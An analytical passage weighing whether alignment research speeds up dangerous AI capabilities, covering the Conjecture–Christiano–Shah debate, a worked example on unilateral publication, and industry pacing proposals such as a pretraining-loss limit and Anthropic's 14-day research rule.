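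A researcher who does a tenth of a subfield's work contributes a tenth of that subfield's progress, not a tenth of all progress. If robustness is 1% of what dangerous AI still needs, a tenth of a year's robustness work brings dangerous AI about nine hours closer. That is ten times an equal share in a field of 10,000. If robustness is the last missing piece, the same work could bring it more than a month closer. Having few people in a subfield therefore matters most when the subfield is a bottleneck, which depends on what else dangerous AI still needs.

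Steiner worries more about research that unlocks entirely new capabilities than about research that makes existing products 5% better. Doing nothing is a poor strategy unless every path to a safe design passes through dangerous designs much earlier. Never holding back is also a poor strategy, because some projects look safe and profitable only until you think a few steps ahead. Steiner recommends listing the technologies that a result might unlock and imagining in detail how other people would use it. This doesn't produce an estimate, but it can show that an estimate has the wrong sign.

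### A rule instead of a calculation

If the inputs are this uncertain, a strict rule might work better than an estimate. Conjecture would accept advancing capabilities only when the case for it is overwhelming. It gives three reasons why a plausible case isn't enough: people have incentives to find excuses, any group can act alone, and small accelerations add up.

On incentives, Shah agreed that the wider world puts more effort into arguing for capabilities work than for caution, but he didn't think this was true of alignment researchers' arguments to one another. The only arguments for acceleration he could think of were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one other short post, compared with a long essay on slowing AI down and a whole forum category about restraining it. Shah also pointed out that "others would soon have done it" is a claim that the harm is small.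 It can't justify pure capabilities work because it gives no reason to do that work.

Conjecture replied that alignment researchers belong to the wider world too, and that many work at companies that build advanced AI. Even a moderate shared bias would matter. With the independent errors used above, the average cost was 19% of the benefit. If everyone who supplied the inputs had chosen values whose product was five times too low, the true average would be about 95%, and the safety field would barely break even. An individual can correct for a known bias by multiplying the cost, but nobody has measured this one.

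The second reason, that any group can act alone, supports a higher standard even when nobody is biased. Suppose groups independently estimate the value of publishing the same result, which is either −1 or +1, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary standard lets a group publish if its estimate is above 0, while a strict one requires an estimate above 3.

| Who can publish | Standard | Chance that someone publishes a harmful result (−1) | Chance that someone publishes a good result (+1) |
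|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Above 0 | 31% | 69% |
| One group | Above 3 | 2% | 16% |
| Ten groups | Above 0 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| Ten groups | Above 3 | 21% | 82% |

With ten groups, the strict standard prevents most of the harmful publications and loses less than a fifth of the good ones. With one group, it stops five out of six good results. Conjecture's rule therefore makes sense for a discovery that many groups already have and could release, but much less for a project only one team could do. The rule also helps less if the groups have read the same forum posts and make the same mistakes, because ten groups that share one opinion act like a single group.

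The third reason, that small accelerations add up, is correct but often already part of the calculation. If a hundred average teams each shorten the timeline by 53 minutes, together they shorten it by about 3.7 days. They also produce a hundred times as much safety progress as one team, so the harm is still 10% of the benefit. Christiano's A × B × C starts from the whole field and already includes this sum, so adding it again would count the same harm twice.

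The objection does apply when each team rounds its 53 minutes down to nothing, because the total for a hundred teams then comes to zero instead of 3.7 days. It also applies when several teams excuse themselves by pointing to one another, as in the earlier example of three teams that would all have found the same trick. Finally, it applies when the effects interact. Investors may be unmoved by one impressive demonstration but convinced by the tenth that a race has begun, and no team's separate estimate will include that.

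Christiano mainly replied that Conjecture's argument had to be quantitative to be useful. If Conjecture thinks B is 10 and Christiano thinks it is 0.1, they can discuss what safety researchers have contributed to capabilities. Shah also wanted Conjecture to write down equations and put numbers in them. Both had a good point, since a demand for overwhelming evidence doesn't establish how large the harm is. But an error in the estimate more easily reverses a decision that is close to the line between good and harm, and Christiano placed deliberate acceleration closer to that line than side effects.

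OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can monitor and understand their models better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Kaplan gave GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876 and a capability score of 137, while the reasoning model o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. It also wouldn't have covered any safety method that, like RLHF, makes a model more useful after pretraining.

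Anthropic has adopted a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which work counts as safety, so a project that improves both safety and capabilities could be exempt.
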